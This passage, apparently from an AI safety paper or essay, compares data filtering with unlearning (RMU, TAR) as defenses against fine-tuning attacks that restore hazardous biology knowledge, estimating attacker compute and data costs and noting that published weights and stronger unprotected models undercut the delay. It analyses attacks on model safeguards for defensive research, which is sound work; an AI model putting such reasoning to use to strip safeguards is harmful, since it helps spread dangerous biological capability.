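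Filtering differs most from unlearning in the data an attacker needs. An attacker has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks, whereas the attacks on RMU and TAR only had to restore what the weights still held. A handful of examples was therefore enough against RMU, and retain text was enough against TAR.

### What a hundredfold delay is worth

Suppose an unlearned model reaches a worrying score after 100 steps and a data-filtered model reaches it after 10,000, so that $h = 100$. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes on one GPU for the first model and 34 hours for the second. If the attacker needs only more computing time, this hundredfold delay would stop hardly anyone who could manage the shorter attack.

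Now suppose that suitable text is scarce and costs $1,000 per million tokens to collect and check, a price invented for this example. The short attack reads about 3 million tokens, which cost $3,000. The long attack makes two passes over about 150 million tokens, which cost $150,000. The same ratio would now put the attack beyond most individuals and small groups, but not a government. Resistance to fine-tuning can be useful without being permanent, as long as it multiplies the attacker's need for something they are short of.

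The cost also falls only on the first successful attacker. Once that person publishes the fine-tuned weights, everyone else can download them for nothing.

Delaying an attacker achieves nothing if an equally good model is available without the safeguard. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full WMDP biology test, almost 20 points more than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Anyone looking for that knowledge would use Llama rather than train the filtered model for 34 GPU-hours. The same delay would matter much more in a model that was better at biology than any unprotected model available for download.
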